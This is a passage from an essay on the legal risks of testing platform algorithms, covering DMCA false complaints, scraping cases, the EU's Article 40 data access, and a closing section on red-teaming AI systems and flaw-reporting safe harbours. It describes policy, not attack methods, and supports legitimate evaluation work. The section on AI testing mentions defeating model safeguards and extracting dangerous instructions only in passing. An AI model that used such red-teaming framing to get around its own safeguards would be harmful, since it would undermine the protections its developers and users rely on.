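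The DMCA also requires a takedown notice to come from someone with authority to act "on behalf of the owner of an exclusive right that is allegedly infringed", and the sender must confirm that authority under penalty of perjury. The Israeli researchers posed as the rights holder, which was safer in Israel because the country had no notice-and-takedown statute and so no such declaration to sign. A team that copied their method in the United States would take a much greater risk.

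The tester could avoid the perjury problem by writing and recording her own song, so that she could truthfully say she owned the rights. But if she also uploaded the song herself, it isn't infringing, and the DMCA makes anyone who knowingly claims otherwise liable for the resulting losses, including the platform's costs and legal fees. Testing whether a site checks complaints requires sending it a false one. Careful design does less to remove this obstacle than any of the others, and neither *Van Buren* nor *Sandvig* affects it.

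### Deception and burden

Even a lawful test can be unfair to the platform. Perel and Elkin-Koren accept that their method deceives its subjects, but say that a study should use only as much deception as its aims require and that the researchers should afterwards explain its purpose and why they used deception. This is the usual standard for experiments on people, and it suits this case fairly well because an employee may have to deal with a false complaint.

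They also address the concern that test files could damage a site's reputation or burden it, as a denial-of-service attack does by flooding a server with traffic. They stress the value of examining the "algorithms that regulate humans' behavior", even where an experiment has some economic effect on the platform, and make researchers responsible for keeping the harm small. That answer is sufficient for nine files per site, but it works less well for the broad public participation that the essay recommends. If a thousand people each sent a small image site a few false complaints, users with real complaints would wait longer for the staff to handle them.

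### A safe harbour for research

Researchers can carry out some of the 2017 remedies themselves, such as asking rights holders for permission, limiting deception and telling platforms about the test afterwards. These steps make a study more defensible, but they don't protect researchers from a platform that decides to sue. According to IPKat, Perel therefore called for a safe harbour for research at Tilburg, citing the risk of violating terms of use and the CFAA.

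Relief from the CFAA would have been the most valuable part of such a safe harbour in 2017, but the law has changed since then, and a researcher would now gain more from protection against contract claims, account closure and liability for test complaints. Platforms could grant some of this without legislation. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to permit automated collection of public data for journalism and research in the public interest, on condition that it protected users' privacy, as Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in *Facebook's terms of service obstruct important journalistic research*. A company can quickly add such a promise to its terms, but it can also withdraw it, and the promise would not bind a film studio whose clip the researcher had uploaded.

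A safe harbour for researchers also has to define who counts as one. Limiting it to universities would make it easy to administer and would have covered the Israeli team, which had ethics approval, but would exclude the ordinary citizens whom Perel and Elkin-Koren hoped to encourage. Opening it to anybody acting in good faith would serve that aim better, but pirates could invoke it while looking for a filter's weak points. It seems better to set conditions on conduct, such as a cap on the number of uploads and prompt removal of infringing files, than to require a university post.

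In *Paving the Way for the Right to Research Platform Data* (2023), Perel, Elkin-Koren and Aline Iramina later argued for legal immunity in appropriate cases. Even with immunity, platforms can still make testing difficult. In *Unlocking Platform Data for Research* (2025), Elkin-Koren, Perel and Ohad Somech conclude that researchers will get an affirmative right to use platform data only if legislatures create one.

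## From tinkering to researcher access to platforms and AI systems

After 2017, Perel and Elkin-Koren kept studying what outsiders can learn about platforms, but shifted their attention from testing software to obtaining data. Perel's CV at Netanya Academic College lists several years of work on online remedies and content moderation, followed by a series of talks on access to platform data from November 2022. She hosted an event in Tel Aviv in September 2024 on the legal barriers to scraping, and another in Amsterdam in July 2025 on scraping for research. The barriers were much the same as in the 2017 essay, and she still wanted a safe harbour, but now mainly for people who collect data.

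### A right to research

The 2023 paper with Aline Iramina gives an example of the problem. In 2021 a New York University team was studying misinformation in political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which sent the researchers the political ads that Facebook had shown them. Facebook deactivated the researchers' accounts and threatened legal action for breach of its terms. It cited its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied that those commitments did not rule out good-faith research. The team had put nothing false into Facebook, so researchers can face such a response even without the deception that tinkering requires.

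Iramina and colleagues welcome the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges large platforms to share some data, but think it too narrow because it is aimed at research that helps hold platforms to account. A platform may still refuse access to a scientist who wants to use social media posts to detect disease outbreaks early, because she is not investigating the platform. They therefore want a right to research that covers science in general, with immunity from lawsuits for researchers whose access goes somewhat beyond what the DSA allows.

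This right would serve many more purposes than black-box tinkering. But it concerns existing data, and would not obviously protect someone who uploads a test file to see what happens.

### Three tools from private law

American researchers have no equivalent of the DSA. Elkin-Koren, Perel and Ohad Somech examined these researchers' legal position in the book chapter *Access to Platform Data and the Right to Research under US Law* (2023) and in a 2025 article in the *Indiana Law Journal*. In the article, they look for help in contract, copyright and tort law, which courts could apply without waiting for Congress.

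Its main tool is copyright preemption. State law governs contracts, and it gives way where it conflicts with a federal statute such as the Copyright Act. Much platform data consists of posts that users wrote and own. The rest, such as records of users' clicks, is raw material that copyright law leaves free by design. A platform that bans all copying of this data gives itself something like a copyright over material it does not own, and leaves no room for fair use. Elkin-Koren, Perel and Somech argue that courts should refuse to enforce such a ban against researchers.

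They also want courts to read standard-form bans narrowly. And they propose using nuisance law, which normally deals with neighbours' noise and smells, to let researchers demand the removal of technical barriers around public data that nobody owns.

These tools fall short of the affirmative right they want legislatures to create. Preemption, for example, is only a defence. It helps a researcher who already has the posts and faces a lawsuit, but it cannot make a platform hand over anything or keep her account open. They conclude that private law works best alongside European-style legislation.

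### Preemption in court

The best test of the main argument is *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd.*, a case in the Northern District of California. X sued Bright Data in July 2023 for scraping public posts and selling them. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024, and his reasoning on copying data closely matches the argument that Elkin-Koren, Perel and Somech published a year later.

X's terms say that users own what they post. X gets only a non-exclusive licence, which lets it display a user's photograph but gives it no right to stop others from copying the photograph. X was trying to obtain that right through its ban on scraping. Alsup found that the ban conflicted with copyright law in three ways: it interfered with the users' own rights, blocked copying that might be fair use, and restricted the copying of facts, such as usernames and likes, that no one can own. He also weighed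 the state's interest in enforcing the contract. He said a platform protecting its users' privacy might have a better case, but X was willing to let others copy the posts if they paid.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, by Ohio State law professor Guy Rub, explains why this mattered. Meta had lost a similar case a few months earlier because Bright Data had scraped without logging in, which the court thought Meta's terms didn't cover. That was a narrow reading of the contract, much like the second tool, and Rub points out that a platform can defeat it by drafting better terms. A platform can't avoid preemption that way, but Rub doubted that Alsup's ruling would settle the question, since LinkedIn had eventually won against hiQ by enforcing its user agreement.

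His caution proved justified in November 2024, when the Northern District of California again rejected X's claims over copying but allowed new claims over access to go ahead. X now alleged that scrapers forced it to buy 10–20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and that Bright Data must have used fake accounts on a huge scale. The court found these allegations sufficient for claims of trespass, breach of contract and deceptive business practices. The companies reached a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*), leaving the preemption ruling untested on appeal.

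Later decisions have reached different results on preemption. In March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, another judge in the same district found that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic over the scraping of training data, and sent the case back to state court. The dispute was about which court should hear the case, so the ruling did not directly reject Alsup's approach. In August, Mealey's (2026) reported that a federal judge in New York had dismissed as preempted Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity.

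Reddit's main claim in New York survived, however, because it rested on the anti-circumvention rules. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court accepted CAPTCHAs and bot detection as access controls, even though any human could read the same content. Preemption does not defeat such a claim, because the anti-circumvention rules are federal law. According to ZwillGen's *Alternative Data*, plaintiffs are turning to these rules partly to avoid the *Bright Data* problem. The rules still pose little risk to a researcher who uploads nine files by hand, but one who writes a program to run hundreds of sock puppets past a CAPTCHA faces more risk than in 2017.

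The nuisance proposal looks weaker still. Even Alsup, who was receptive to preemption, said the law generally allows X to use CAPTCHAs and limit how many posts a visitor may view. A court would have to go well beyond his position to order a platform to remove these barriers.

Preemption does very little to protect black-box tinkering in particular. A rule against false complaints or misleading accounts does not give the platform control over copying, so copyright law does not obviously preempt it. The requirement of damage is more helpful to a small test. Alsup dismissed X's first access claims because X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers, and California law does not allow a contract claim without damage.

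Research also got some protection from X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts and published critical reports. In March 2024, the court ruled against X, holding that it could not recover lost advertising revenue as contract damages. The court also saw the suit as an attempt to punish speech. X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes the appeal judges as sceptical of X's arguments.

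Alsup's exception for privacy may prove important. Perel, Somech and Elkin-Koren examined the terms of use of 279 platforms to see how contracts enclose publicly visible data. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of *Data enclosure by digital platforms*, they found that privacy regulation had made enclosure easier. Platforms restricted outsiders' access while widening their own freedom to use the data and share it with partners. If that pattern is common, courts will need to ask whether a ban defended on privacy grounds protects users, because a platform that sells the same data to its partners has a weak claim to the exception.

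### What Article 40 gives researchers

Platforms used to offer researchers much of this data voluntarily through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. The Open Data Institute recounts how platforms withdrew that access as the data became more valuable. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DSA's access programmes then made researchers optimistic.

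Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. One covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* notes that this route is open to a wide range of non-commercial researchers, including people at non-profit organisations. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to freedom of expression.

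The other route covers non-public data and is open only to researchers affiliated with a research organisation. They apply to a national regulator, which checks the application and sends the platform a formal request. The platform may ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers could not use this route until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

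Enforcement started slowly and dealt first with public data. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Enabling Research with Publicly Accessible Platform Data* (2024) records that the Commission asked 17 platforms how they were complying, and the institute had serious concerns about the answers researchers were getting. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. Article 40 comes closest to the 2017 essay here, because it treats a ban in the terms of service as a possible breach of the platform's own duties.

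Even so, receiving data is quite different from running a test. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a video platform's copyright filter blocks lawful parody. With approval under Article 40, she could ask for records of blocked uploads, the strength of each match and the outcome of appeals. The records would cover real users' files that never appeared online, which she could not get from an archive of takedown notices or an upload experiment. But she would be relying on the platform to compile the records honestly and completely, and she could not find out how the filter would treat a clip that no one had yet uploaded.

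The two methods work well together. She could upload ten parodies of her own, note which ones the filter blocked, and check whether all of those appear in the records. If any are missing, the records are incomplete and she has a reason to go back to the regulator. However, Article 40 does not expressly entitle her to upload the parodies, and it does not excuse a false complaint.

Other countries are considering similar laws. Tech Policy Press' *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* reports that US senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and that a British taskforce favours having several routes to data at once. A legal right to data may not be enough to get a study published. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* warns that journals are wary of disputed data, and that some want the company under study to have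 authorised the research.

### Testing AI systems

In some ways an AI chatbot is easier to tinker with than an upload filter. The tester types a question and gets an answer within seconds, without inventing a dispute or sending anyone a false complaint. But she has to ask each question many times because the answers vary, and the company may change the model without telling her or close her account. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, often from quite vague prompts, and Midjourney banned him. His testing of how an automated system handles copyright was very close to what Perel and Elkin-Koren did.

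Southen, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in March 2024. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. *A Safe Harbor* asked AI companies for a legal promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. For the technical promise, it suggested that companies could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who counts as a researcher. This promise probably matters more in practice, since even an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from suspending an account.

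The companies' terms may be harder to enforce in court than they look. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson and Lemley argue that many of them should be unenforceable, partly because they deter good-faith research and create "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They acknowledge that companies would then have fewer tools against harmful misuse, and would prefer that legislatures draw the line between good and bad uses. Even without an enforceable contract, a company can still block an account.

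Longpre and a larger group followed up in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after a tester finds a flaw in an AI system. They defined flaws broadly, to include safety failures and bias as well as security holes. They proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept these reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. The shared system is needed because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's, so reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed. Perel and Elkin-Koren told the sites about their experiment afterwards, but had no procedure for getting anything fixed.

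Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its disclosure policy to some academic research on model safety, and in August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that reliably defeat its safeguards. Such programmes protect people who look for problems the company wants found. Anthropic's was by invitation and had no obvious place for a researcher studying how a chatbot treats copyrighted books.

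Companies have also given access to evaluators they chose. OpenAI has given early access to some of its models to METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR has also evaluated Anthropic's models.

An evaluator with early access can find a problem before the public encounters it, which an outside tester cannot do. But the company chooses the evaluator, and Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 that this makes company-run access a poor substitute for independent research. Article 40 at least puts a regulator between the platform and the applicant.

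An uninvited tester can still buy an account, ask the model anything the terms allow, and publish the results without showing them to the company first. If she breaks the terms, for instance by trying to extract dangerous instructions, she risks losing the account. If a model's weights are free for anyone to download, she can run it on her own computer, where no one can suspend her, and inspect its inner workings. But she won't learn from this how a commercial chatbot behaves, since the company adds its own filters and instructions.

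### How much came from the essay

The clearest link between black-box tinkering and these debates is Perel and Elkin-Koren's own later work. They used the safe harbour from the 2017 essay in their work on platform data, and Elkin-Koren (2024) later wrote about copyright and contract in the age of generative AI, thanking Perel and Somech for comments.

No direct influence on AI policy is documented outside Perel and Elkin-Koren's own work. The AI safe harbour proposal resembles theirs, but it has closer precedents. Security researchers had long negotiated promises of this kind with software companies, and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook for a research exemption in 2018. The institute also published the 2024 AI proposal on its blog. Its litigator Alex Abdo later contributed to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a set of proposals on platform data.

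Some of the similarity comes from older scholarship available to everyone in the field. Alsup's order cites a 1999 article by Lemley on contracts that override copyright, so both Henderson and Lemley and the Israeli scholars could draw on the preemption argument. Both groups published 2025 articles in the same issue of the *Indiana Law Journal*. Henderson had also co-written the safe-harbour proposal, but it appeared in 2024, so the shared issue can't have inspired it. Even a citation to the 2017 essay would be modest evidence, because law review articles cite hundreds of works. Showing that Perel and Elkin-Koren had shaped what AI researchers asked for would require an acknowledgement, or a proposal that adopts the essay's method or reasoning and credits it.
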